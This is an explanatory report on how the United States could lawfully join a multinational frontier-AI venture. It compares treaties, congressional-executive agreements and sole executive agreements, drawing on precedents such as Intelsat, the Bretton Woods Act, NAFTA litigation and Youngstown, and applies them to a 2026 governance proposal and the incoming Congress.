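# How the United States could join a multinational AI venture: treaties, executive agreements and chartered corporations

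## What joining a multinational AI venture would require of US law

A multinational AI venture is a project in which several governments jointly pay for, own and direct the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Training one takes very large numbers of specialised chips and produces a set of numerical values called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the partners would be sharing something far easier to copy than a satellite or a particle accelerator.

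The closest American precedent is the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company that Congress created in 1962. Two years later, the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, an international organisation that owned a worldwide system of communications satellites. Comsat held the American share of Intelsat and managed the organisation.

To join a similar venture for AI, the United States would need four things. The first is an agreement with the other governments, which could take several forms under US law, each with its own approvals. The second is an American participant, which could be a federal department, a government corporation (one that the federal government owns or controls and uses for public functions) or a chartered company like Comsat, set up under an act of Congress but possibly with private owners. The third is money, which the Constitution lets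 the Treasury pay out only under an appropriation, a statute that releases funds for a stated purpose. The fourth is permission to share the technology, because US export controls restrict the transfer of some hardware, software and technical data to foreigners, including allies.

Failure on any one of these can stop the venture. If Congress appropriates no money, the venture gets no federal contribution, even if the agreement has been signed. An American company without the necessary export licences, however well funded, cannot lawfully give its partners the controlled technology they joined to get.

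### Four kinds of agreement

The word "treaty" has a broader meaning in international law than in US law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies it to any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the agreement's title. In US constitutional law, the word usually covers only agreements that go through the procedure in Article II of the Constitution.

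An Article II treaty is an international agreement that the President may ratify only after two thirds of the senators present consent. The House of Representatives has no vote on ratification. A congressional-executive agreement is a binding international agreement that both houses authorize by statute, either before or after the negotiations. A sole executive agreement is also binding internationally, but the President makes it using only the President's own constitutional powers. A non-binding arrangement is a declaration or memorandum that states intentions and creates no obligation under international law.

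Every kind of agreement except the non-binding arrangement can therefore be a treaty in the international sense. For example, Mexico and Canada can hold the United States to their 2020 trade agreement as a treaty, even though both houses of Congress approved it by ordinary statute rather than the Senate approving it by the two-thirds vote in Article II. How the United States approves an agreement matters less to an ally than whether the agreement is binding, but it matters a great deal inside the United States because it determines who can block the venture.

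Much of what governments have agreed on AI in 2026 looks non-binding. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six countries and ten AI companies backed a "Paris call" under which the companies promise some independent testing and early warnings. How anyone would enforce it is unclear, and the US government has not signed. The United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, with nine partners including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the declaration covers secure supply chains for AI and provides for working groups. Its legal force depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves, and a text of shared aims and working groups suggests that they did not, although the press called it an agreement. Such a declaration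 can start a partnership but cannot oblige a member to pay for a datacentre.

### The proposal to copy Intelsat

The idea of using Intelsat as a template comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a paper by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought. The paper considers how governments should design an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar preferred Intelsat because they expected AGI to be used mainly in commerce, and Intelsat ran a commercial service that also had strategic value.

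The strongest evidence is that the United States chose to work with partners on satellite communications when it could have acted alone. Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares and had ordered the first satellite before the founding agreement existed. The US government wanted to win world opinion quickly in its rivalry with the Soviet Union, and to prevent a private system under AT&T that would have served mainly rich countries. It kept most of the votes at first, but accepted that important decisions needed some allied support and promised to renegotiate later, when it lost influence. The arrangement was set up quickly, with the agreement reached two years after the 1962 Act and worldwide coverage achieved by 1969.

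MacAskill and Hadshar do not argue that a multilateral AGI project is the right policy, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They leave membership, voting shares and enforcement for others to work out. They also list differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would matter more to the military, and the United States depends on allies for AI in a way it did not for satellites. TSMC in Taiwan makes the advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that chipmakers cannot replace. This dependence gives allies more bargaining power and might slow negotiations.

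The most awkward difference for US law is the position of private companies. In the 1960s the government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American launcher, so Congress could charter a new company and assign it the field. Private firms now lead AI development and own nearly all the chips, so a charter alone would not give its holder a frontier model.

Ten months later MacAskill developed the analogy into a design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note that includes a draft treaty in plain English. The founders would be the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries from the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The project would hire one or more companies,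 such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and concedes that putting even that much into one project might be politically hard for governments.

He calls the note "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and does not plan to continue the line of research it belongs to. He only tentatively prefers an international project, and worries that it could be more bureaucratic, make worse decisions and concentrate more power than well-regulated private development. He thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders come to expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progress speeds up enormously, but he thinks they probably will not.

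### Six parts of control

MacAskill proposes giving the United States 52% of the votes. That share alone does not determine who controls the venture, because control has at least six parts and a government can hold some without the others.

| Part of control | What it settles | MacAskill's 2026 design |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | How much each member counts in ordinary decisions | 52% for the United States, 15% for the eight other founders together; a simple majority decides |
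| Veto | Who can block an important decision | Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders |
| Daily management | Who runs the work between meetings | Companies under contract, beneath a board of governments |
| Possession of the model weights | Who can physically run, copy or withhold the model | Each founder holds an encrypted part; two thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt |
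| Authority over outside companies | Whether the venture can restrict developers that do not belong to it | Members ban frontier training outside the project |
| Exit | How a member leaves and what it takes along | The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause; members make new arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner |

With 52% of the votes, the United States could pass any ordinary decision alone. A two-thirds majority is required for major decisions, which include choosing the developer, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty. The United States could block any of these, because the others cannot reach two thirds of the votes without it. Four of the other eight founders could also block a major decision together, because the five left in favour would be less than two thirds of the nine founders.

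The allies have less protection than it seems, though. Outside buyers are to purchase 23% of the equity in stages, and companies that buy in get no votes. If unsold and company-held shares do not count, the United States would start with 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two thirds. Its share would be higher still if the 10% set aside for cooperating countries carries no votes. The allies' only protection would then be the separate requirement that two thirds of the founders agree, which is in MacAskill's summary but not in his draft treaty.

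The United States could win every vote and still be unable to run the model. If each founder counts once, six allies could decrypt the weights without American consent, while the United States would need more than four allies to do so. Half the datacentres would be on American soil, but leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. MacAskill included these safeguards to guard against an American seizure of the project.

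The project's authority over outside companies would reach furthest into domestic law. The note's summary says members would ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is milder and would let a developer in a member country train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations if the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research in any meaningful way. The project could also change the threshold, which would give an international board control over a legal limit on American companies. Lawyers call such a transfer of decision-making power from a US institution to another body a delegation. Changing the threshold is not listed among the major decisions, so the American majority could presumably do so alone, but the formal power would still belong to the board.

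### Whether sharing spreads the technology

The main objection to a joint venture is that it would spread the technology it was meant to control. Every added government brings more staff and more sites from which a spy could steal model weights or methods. Someone could accept all the claimed benefits and still reject the plan for this reason. MacAskill himself lists harder information security as a disadvantage of an international project compared with a purely American one.

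Supporters reply that the founders can keep the membership small, or give full technical access to a few countries and limited access to the rest. They add that the project can impose strict security on its contractors and split the weights so that no member holds a usable copy. They also argue that countries with a stake in the venture have less reason to build rival models.

These replies have some merit, but they make the venture less appealing. Intelsat gave members free access to its inventions and technical data, and MacAskill and Hadshar count access to the technology among European governments' main gains. An AI venture that withholds the weights gives allies less reason to join. Limiting membership involves a similar trade-off. MacAskill and Hadshar suggested that a Five Eyes project would face fewer difficulties over trust, but the 2026 design adds four more countries because their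 place in the chip supply chain gives them leverage. Splitting the weights is proposed only "if technically feasible", and it mainly protects stored copies, because a datacentre running the model needs the weights in usable form unless special hardware or software keeps them encrypted during use.

Intelsat's staff struggled to obtain technical information about US military satellites because of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on exporting defence technology. An AI venture would face the same problem with its core product.

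### Who holds frontier AI in late 2026

Private companies hold the leading American models, and buying into at least one of these companies is now very expensive. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, including planned private placements with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to The American Conservative's *Anthropic Completes Biggest IPO in History* (2026). A joint venture would have to contract with such firms, buy into them, regulate them or compete with them.

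Washington is now discussing public ownership of AI companies, but as a domestic matter. In June, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described both President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders as open to partial government ownership. A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea of giving US sovereign funds a 5% stake in each leading AI company. The government already holds stakes in 41 businesses, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. A Cato analyst says in the same article that the administration acquired them without approval from Congress. A minority stake in an AI company does not bring in foreign partners or give the government possession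 of the model weights.

No US law or bill in the news by early December 2026 appears to propose joint development with allies. The most far-reaching bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sanders and Casar, would almost certainly forbid a venture to build AGI, because it defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill does call for international agreements, but to stop development. Both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, are in committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and they lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The administration leans toward less regulation. The Standard also notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before developers release new models, a policy that is hard to reconcile with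 an international board that approves training runs.

Proposals for international cooperation on AI have mostly concerned rules. At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led alliance to set AI standards. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported no binding outcome. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

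The one allied plan for joint development does not include the United States. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative on 2 December. The French presidency described its research as "sovereign" in *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). A consortium of governments is to own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire the researchers and choose the projects. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the first phase should bring together more than €1 billion in resources, much of it computing time and engineering help. That is about a hundredth of what Anthropic raised in November. The expected start is the second quarter of 2027, and one aim is to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector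 on AI frontier research lab*. The founders have not yet decided how to license the laboratory's models or their weights.

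## Getting approval from the Senate or from both houses of Congress

A president who wanted a binding agreement on joint AI development could submit it to the Senate as an Article II treaty or to both houses as a congressional-executive agreement. Either way, the President would have to act first, because Congress cannot negotiate an international agreement itself. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements* that the Constitution gives the executive branch the main responsibility for making such agreements.

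The route affects how many votes the venture needs and how vulnerable it is to a constitutional challenge. Approval by both houses looks easier for a venture like the one MacAskill proposes, because even a treaty would need the House to pass laws and provide money. The argument for a treaty is strongest if the members also agree to restrict AI development outside the venture.

### Permission to negotiate

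Both routes begin with the Circular 175 procedure, a set of State Department rules named after a 1955 circular. Under the department's *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), American officials need written approval from the Secretary of State, or an officer acting for the Secretary, before they hold even exploratory talks with another government about a significant agreement. They also need permission to sign, although they can request both permissions together.

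The officials who want the agreement write a memorandum to the Secretary that includes plans for consulting Congress. The department's lawyers add an opinion on the agreement's legal basis. Other agencies with a large stake must clear the request. For an AI venture, these would surely include the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, which administers many of the export controls on chips.

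Money is likely to cause the most trouble at this stage. The department will not authorize negotiators to promise funds beyond the approved budget unless the President's budget includes the money or the President has decided to request it. American negotiators therefore could not promise to fund a share of a $1 trillion training run before the White House had considered the cost.

Secrecy could also be awkward, because negotiators are supposed to avoid terms that would prevent publication of the agreement. But the department does not publish classified agreements, so the partners might put the venture's constitution in a public text and the security arrangements for the model weights in a classified one.

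The manual dates from 2006, and in 2023 the State Department updated its rules on how other agencies consult the Secretary. These procedures do not give Congress a vote, but they mean that much of the legal and budgetary work has to happen before the allies have a text to sign.

### From signature to ratification

Signing a treaty does not yet commit the United States to carry it out. *Status of Multilateral Space Agreements in International and United States Law* (Gantt, 2002) explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that has signed a treaty must avoid defeating its purpose while deciding whether to join. After signing an AI treaty, the United States could not sabotage the project, but it would not yet have to provide what the treaty required, such as a datacentre.

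The President next sends the treaty to the Senate with explanatory documents, and the Senate refers it to the Foreign Relations Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a study prepared for that committee, traces the process from negotiation to termination. The committee can hold hearings, but it has no deadline and can take no action at all. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, so it can remain pending for a very long time. The Vienna Convention went to the Senate in 1971, and the Senate has never consented to it.

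If the committee supports the treaty, it sends the full Senate a resolution of advice and consent. Senators can attach conditions to this resolution. A reservation changes the obligations that the United States accepts, while an understanding explains how the country interprets a term. Senators can also add a declaration, for example that the treaty will have no effect in American courts without further legislation.

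A simple majority of senators can add a condition to the resolution, even though passing the resolution takes two thirds. Fifty-one senators could therefore insist that the United States never agree to release the model's weights, and the treaty's supporters would have to accept this or lose the treaty. The other governments might object because they had negotiated different terms.

The final vote on a treaty requires two thirds of the senators present. *The internal legal regime*, a survey of American treaty practice, shows that 34 votes could be enough, since a quorum is 51 senators, but a major treaty would need more because its opponents would attend.

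Even then, the treaty does not bind the United States until the President ratifies it by signing a formal instrument and depositing it with whoever keeps the treaty's records. The President can refuse, for instance if the Senate's conditions have made the agreement unacceptable.

### Why a treaty would still need the House

A ratified treaty binds the United States internationally, but it may not change what American courts and agencies can do. A treaty is self-executing if courts or agencies can apply it without further legislation. Gantt notes that an agreement is not self-executing if it needs an appropriation or if its terms call for legislation.

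The Supreme Court showed how much this matters in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States violated the rights of 51 Mexican nationals by not telling them after their arrest that they could contact their consulate. It ruled that American courts must review their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused to reopen the case of José Medellín, one of the 51.

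The Supreme Court sided with Texas. It accepted that treaties obliged the United States under international law to comply with the judgment, but held that those treaties did not make the judgment enforceable in American courts. The President could not make it enforceable alone, so Congress would have to pass a law.

An AI treaty could easily run into the same problem. If the United States merely promised its partners to impose the limit MacAskill's draft sets on outside training runs, an American company could probably ignore the limit until Congress made it law. The partners could complain that the United States had broken its promise, but they could not ask an American judge to stop the training run.

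Careful drafting could make some treaty clauses self-executing, such as those giving the venture legal immunities. But a treaty cannot appropriate money, so the House would have to approve at least the funding, and probably the limits on companies as well. The Senate's consent to the treaty would not oblige the House to approve either.

### Approval by both houses

A congressional-executive agreement involves the House from the start. Gantt distinguishes between agreements that Congress authorizes in advance and those it approves after the text is written. Congress normally approves a finished agreement through a bill or joint resolution, which needs a majority in each house and then the President's signature.

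The State Department also recognizes a variant in which Congress sets a waiting period and the agreement can proceed unless Congress disapproves it before the period ends. A treaty can also authorize later agreements. If an AI venture's founding treaty did so, the President could conclude agreements on matters such as new datacentres without returning to the Senate each time.

Advance authorization lets negotiators offer their partners a venture that Congress already supports, but members have to trust the President with details they have not seen. If members vote after the negotiations instead, they can read the text first, but they might reject an agreement that other governments have spent years negotiating.

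For trade agreements, Congress has often reduced this risk by promising in advance to hold a vote without amendments. It approved the agreement that created the World Trade Organization this way. A similar promise for AI would reassure the allies that no senator could rewrite the voting shares, but passing the law that made the promise would be difficult.

The difference in the number of votes required can decide the outcome. In 1993 the Senate passed the bill approving the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) by 61 votes to 38. In 2012 a United Nations treaty on the rights of people with disabilities also received 61 votes to 38, but it failed because it needed 66.

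A single statute can also approve the agreement, create the American participant, change domestic law and authorize spending, although Congress usually appropriates the money separately. With a treaty, the Senate might consent but the House might then refuse to pass the laws needed to carry it out, which would leave the United States bound to promises it could not keep.

### How Congress kept control over the IMF and World Bank

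The Bretton Woods Agreements Act of 1945 brought the United States into the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, and the World Bank, which finances development. Both organisations have shared capital, and members' votes depend largely on how much they contribute. These arrangements are close models for an AI consortium that issues shares.

Congress did not hand future decisions to the President. The Act, which now forms part of the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prevents American officials from taking several steps unless Congress authorizes them by law. They may not:

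- agree to a change in the American quota at the IMF, which determines what the United States contributes and how many votes it has;
- accept amendments to the founding agreement of either organisation;
- buy additional shares in the World Bank, or vote to increase its capital if the United States would have to contribute more;
- lend money to either organisation.

Congress used looser controls for some other decisions. The Treasury need only give Congress 60 days' notice before the United States consents to certain IMF borrowing in dollars. American officials may approve some sales of the IMF's gold if the Treasury Secretary certifies that the sales serve one of the purposes named in the Act. Congress gave its original permission to join in a simple provision, recorded in the U.S. Code, that authorized the President to accept membership.

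Congress could write similar rules for an AI venture. It might require a new law before the American representative agreed to raise the US contribution, amend the founding agreement or change the limit on outside training runs. Routine decisions could go ahead without Congress. Decisions to deploy a new model might require only notice to Congress, since a model could be out of date by the time a bill passed.

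These restrictions apply to American officials and do not change the organisation's voting rules. They have the most effect when the organisation cannot act without American votes. Under MacAskill's design, the United States could block any amendment, so a law forbidding its representative to agree to one would give Congress control over that veto.

Needing congressional approval would mean delays for the allies. The IMF's governors approved a major reform of quotas and governance in December 2010, but it could not take effect without the United States, and Congress did not authorize American acceptance until December 2015. In a frontier AI project, a five-year delay would span several generations of models.

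### The Space Station agreement

The International Space Station is a precedent in which Congress was much less involved. The United States, Canada, Japan, Russia and eleven European countries signed its current governing agreement in January 1998. The Dutch treaty register, Verdragenbank, records that the United States ratified the agreement that November, although the Senate never held a two-thirds vote on it. The agreement came into force in March 2001, on the day Russia ratified it.

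Gantt classifies the International Space Station agreement as a congressional-executive agreement that Congress authorized in advance. The executive branch first chose this route for an earlier version, which the partners other than Russia signed in 1988, partly because it doubted that two-thirds of the Senate would approve the agreement in time. It relied on section 205 of the 1958 Space Act, which allows NASA to cooperate internationally, and on section 112 of a later law authorizing NASA's work.

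Neither provision is a fully clear precedent for a similar AI venture. Section 205 refers to agreements made "with the advice and consent of the Senate", which seems to require a treaty. When President Eisenhower signed the Act, he said he understood the section to allow less formal arrangements too, and that any other reading would raise serious constitutional questions. The executive branch still relied on his reading three decades later.

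Section 112 required the government to send the agreement to one committee in each house and wait 30 days before it took effect. The text in *51 U.S.C. § 112* refers to an agreement then under negotiation with Canada, Japan and members of the European Space Agency. It does not mention Russia, which joined in the 1998 version, so Congress had not explicitly approved Russian participation in that section. Extending the old authorization to Russia was still reasonable, since the project was largely the same.

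The station is also organised differently from the proposed AI venture. Its agreement did not create a separate international body to own the project. Each partner generally pays for and builds its own parts, and the United States leads the overall management. The funding obligations depend on each partner's budget process, so the agreement could come into force before Congress had appropriated all the money.

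An AI partnership could copy this structure if each country ran its own datacentres and contributed specific pieces of research. It would be a poor fit if the partners wanted to pool money, issue voting shares and own one model jointly. The Bretton Woods Act is a better guide for that. Section 205 would not help in either case, because it covers only work under the Space Act. Unless government lawyers found authority in another research or defence statute, Congress would have to pass a new law.

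### Whether the two routes are interchangeable

American legal scholars disagree about whether a president can freely choose between the two routes. The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but does not mention congressional-executive agreements. It also does not define "treaty" or say that the Senate procedure is the only way to make an agreement with another country.

Bruce Ackerman and David Golove argued in 1995 that the two routes are fully interchangeable. They conceded that this was not the original system. In their view, it became legitimate in the 1940s, when public opinion turned against letting a third of the Senate block the postwar settlement and the Senate accepted approval by both houses, including for the Bretton Woods agreements. Oona Hathaway went further in 2008 and argued that the United States should use statutes for nearly all its agreements. She considered them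 more democratic, because the House takes part, and more reliable, because Congress can approve an agreement and put it into effect in one law.

Laurence Tribe replied to Ackerman and Golove that changes in political practice cannot amend the Constitution, and that the two-thirds rule would mean little if a president who lacked the votes could choose the other procedure. John Yoo took a middle position, accepting statutes for agreements on matters that the Constitution assigns to Congress, such as foreign trade. He thought treaties were still necessary for other subjects, including some in which Congress and the President share power over national security.

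Tribe's reading of the text is more natural, but it is hard to apply. Almost everyone accepts that some international agreements do not need the Senate's consent, and nobody has found a reliable test for which ones do. Importance alone cannot be the test, since the United States joined the IMF, the World Bank and the World Trade Organization by statute. But presidents still generally use treaties for disarmament and tax, according to Gantt.

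An AI venture could fall on either side of Yoo's line. A consortium that trained a model and sold access to it would look mainly commercial, and Congress has clear powers over foreign commerce and spending. A ban on training frontier models outside the project would look more like arms control. A president worried about this objection could create the joint company by statute and impose the ban by a separate treaty, although the company might then go ahead without the ban.

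### The challenge to NAFTA

The courts had a chance to settle the question when labour unions and a group promoting American-made products sued over NAFTA. They argued that the Constitution's framers had required approval by two thirds of the Senate so that a national majority could not commit everyone to an important agreement. They said NAFTA was important enough to need the Senate's consent as a treaty.

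In 1999, a federal district court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States*. It held that Congress and the President could approve a commercial agreement by statute, even if that agreement was also a treaty in the constitutional sense. On appeal, Judge Betty Fletcher (2001) wrote an opinion for the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit that avoided the constitutional question.

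Her court first decided that the challengers could sue, because NAFTA had plausibly cost American workers jobs and an order against the officials administering it could help. But it held that the choice of procedure was a political question, which the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. The challengers had not given judges a workable way to decide which agreements were important enough to need Senate approval as treaties. Striking down NAFTA could also have damaged relations with Canada and Mexico and cast doubt on other major trade agreements.

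The appeals court therefore set aside the district court's decision and ordered the case dismissed. The unions asked the Supreme Court to intervene. The Justice Department's *United Steelworkers v. USA* presented the issue simply as whether courts could decide the claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

This outcome would help an AI consortium approved by statute, but it would not guarantee that the consortium survived a legal challenge. Fletcher limited the decision to commercial agreements such as NAFTA and wrote that some agreements may well require the Senate's consent. She relied on Congress's explicit power to regulate foreign commerce, which would carry less weight if the agreement mainly concerned weapons or military secrets.

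She also noted that no senator had claimed that only the Senate could approve NAFTA. Senators opposed to sharing frontier AI might well make that claim about an AI agreement. If they did, a court could still refuse to decide because it would have the same difficulty defining a treaty, but it could no longer cite a lack of objection from senators.

### The State Department's eight factors

The courts have largely left the choice to the elected branches, so the State Department's criteria matter a great deal in practice. The department's manual lists eight factors for its lawyers to consider alongside the constitutional requirements. It does not weight them, and for an AI venture they do not all favor the same choice.

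| Factor | How it might apply to an AI venture |
|---|---|
| Commitments or risks affecting the whole nation | Favours a treaty, because leaked weights could endanger national security |
| Intention to affect state laws | Favours a treaty somewhat if the venture would override state rules on AI |
| Whether it can take effect without later legislation | Favours a statute, because the venture needs money and probably new domestic law |
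| Past American practice | Favours a statute for research and shared capital, but a treaty for disarmament |
| The preference of Congress | Unknown; senators may want a treaty, while House members would want a vote |
| The desired degree of formality | Either route can create a binding agreement; a treaty may carry more prestige |
| Duration and urgency | A project lasting decades favours a treaty, but the need for speed favours a statute |
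| General international practice | Other governments would probably expect a formal agreement, but need not care which American procedure approves it |

American practice on international research projects supports the statutory route. Congress provided by statute for American participation in ITER, the international fusion project, as it did for the Space Station. Intelsat's founding agreement of 1964 also did not go through the Senate as a treaty.

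If the right choice is unclear, the State Department's treaty lawyers raise it with colleagues who handle relations with Congress, and they may consult congressional leaders. The Secretary of State can make the final decision within the department. The White House would presumably want to decide for itself on a project as prominent as a joint AGI project.

### Counting the votes in the new Congress

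The Congress elected in November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who vote with them, to the Republicans' 44, according to El Financiero's *Demócratas se la complican a Trump* (2026). The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) gives Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with a few races still undecided at the end of November.

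Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, because opponents can otherwise delay a final vote indefinitely with a filibuster. The figures in the table apply when every member votes and one party is united.

| | Article II treaty | Congressional-executive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Senate votes for approval | 67 | 60 to end debate, then a simple majority |
| Republican senators needed if all 56 Democrats agree | 11 | 4 |
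| Democratic senators needed if all 44 Republicans agree | 23 | 16 |
| Senators who can block it | 34 | 41, by refusing to end debate |
| House votes | None for the treaty itself; 218 for funding and domestic laws | 218 |

A treaty to join the AI venture would therefore need the votes of seven more senators than a statute would. Congress would also have to pass laws to fund the venture and carry out the treaty domestically, which would normally take 60 senators and 218 representatives.

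Defections would make either route harder. Senator Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, is one of the 56. If he alone defected, the treaty would need 12 Republicans and the statute five. In the House, Democrats could lose 41 members and still have 218 votes without any Republicans.

Starting with the Republicans may be more realistic, because President Trump would have to negotiate the agreement or at least accept it. Even if his whole party followed him, he would need at least 42 House Democrats as well as the 16 Democratic senators. A venture that looked like a gift to the President's allies in the AI industry would struggle to win their votes.

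Absences would help a treaty more than a statute, because a treaty needs two thirds of the senators present, while ending debate on a bill normally needs 60 votes regardless of attendance. If ten senators stayed away, the treaty would also need only 60 votes. This could matter if some Republicans disliked the venture but did not want to defeat their own President's agreement.

The Senate could also abolish the filibuster for bills by a simple majority, as it has already done for nominations. The 56 Democrats could then approve an AI agreement by statute without any Republican votes. They could not approve a treaty this way, because the Constitution requires a two-thirds vote.

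Congress would still need a president willing to join the venture. The Rio Times reports that Trump said before the election that he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, although he later suggested that he might cooperate on healthcare. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. If all Democrats voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to join them. Even after an override, the President could decline to conclude the agreement, because Congress would only have authorized it.

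## Acting on the President's authority alone

A president who could not find 60 votes in the Senate could still conclude a sole executive agreement with allies, or sign a non-binding arrangement with them on almost any subject. Neither would be enough for the venture that MacAskill describes, because a president acting alone cannot charter a company, appropriate money or, in most cases, impose new duties on private developers. But a president could do a good deal to start it, for example by directing government laboratories to work with allied ones or by promising allies a say in how American forces use a model.

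### The steel mills test

The usual guide to a president's powers is the Supreme Court's decision in a 1952 dispute over steel mills. That April, with American troops fighting in Korea and steelworkers about to strike, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running. The owners sued, and the Court ruled for them because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman that authority, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952)*.

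Lawyers now rely less on the majority's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, conceded that broad presidential powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. He then sorted presidential actions by what Congress had done about them:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its greatest, because it includes whatever Congress can delegate.
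- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends heavily on events and on how long Congress has stayed silent.
- If Congress has opposed the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its lowest, and the action stands only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* notes that courts often use Justice Jackson's test to decide whether a president has exceeded the office's powers. Jackson called the test "somewhat over-simplified" when he introduced it.

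The President's authority would be stronger for some parts of an AI venture than for others. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 tells the President to support cooperation with strategic allies on AI research and development. A joint programme between government laboratories would therefore have some statutory backing, at least if the agencies could pay for it from their existing budgets. A promise to consult allies before the government deploys a new model would probably fall in what Justice Jackson called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the President authority.

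Ordering an American company to hand its model weights to the venture would look a lot like Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Truman lost partly because Congress had considered in 1947 whether to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it. A president today would need a statute that allowed the order, and the company would probably sue anyway.

### Agreements that the Supreme Court has upheld

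The Constitution gives the President alone the power to recognise foreign governments, and the first important rulings on sole executive agreements arose from the use of that power. In 1933 Roosevelt recognised the Soviet Union in an exchange of letters with its foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov. As part of the agreement, the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims to the American assets of companies it had nationalised.

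The US government then sued to collect. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), it sought money that a Russian metal company had deposited with a New York banker before the Revolution. The Supreme Court held that the agreement did not need the Senate's consent and that it overrode New York's policy against confiscation. The Court ruled the same way in *United States v. Pink* (1942) on the assets of a Russian insurer. It reasoned that a president who can recognise a government can also settle the disputes that impede recognition.

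Four decades later, the Court upheld an agreement unrelated to recognition. In January 1981, President Carter agreed to end American companies' lawsuits against Iran and send their claims to an international tribunal, and Iran released 52 American hostages. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm that claimed Iran owed it about $3.4 million for work on a planned nuclear power plant, challenged the suspension of its lawsuit. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found a statute that let the President release frozen Iranian assets, but none that expressly let him suspend lawsuits. It upheld the suspension anyway because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, stressed that the ruling was narrow.

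*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) extended the effect of such executive agreements on state law. President Clinton had reached an agreement with Germany on a fund to compensate victims of the Nazis, and promised to encourage states to respect it. California passed a law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The agreement did not mention such laws, but the Court struck California's down by five votes to four because it interfered with the President's policy.

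An AI venture could rely on these cases only in part. All four concerned claims over past events, such as lost property or unpaid debts. When the Bush administration cited *Dames & Moore* and *Garamendi* in *Medellín*, the Court replied that those cases rested on a long practice of settling civil claims, and that no similar practice allowed a president to order state courts to reopen criminal cases. Presidents have no long practice of creating multinational technology companies either. An agreement on AI might help the federal government challenge a state AI law that interfered with the venture, but after *Medellín* it would be risky to promise an ally that the challenge would succeed.

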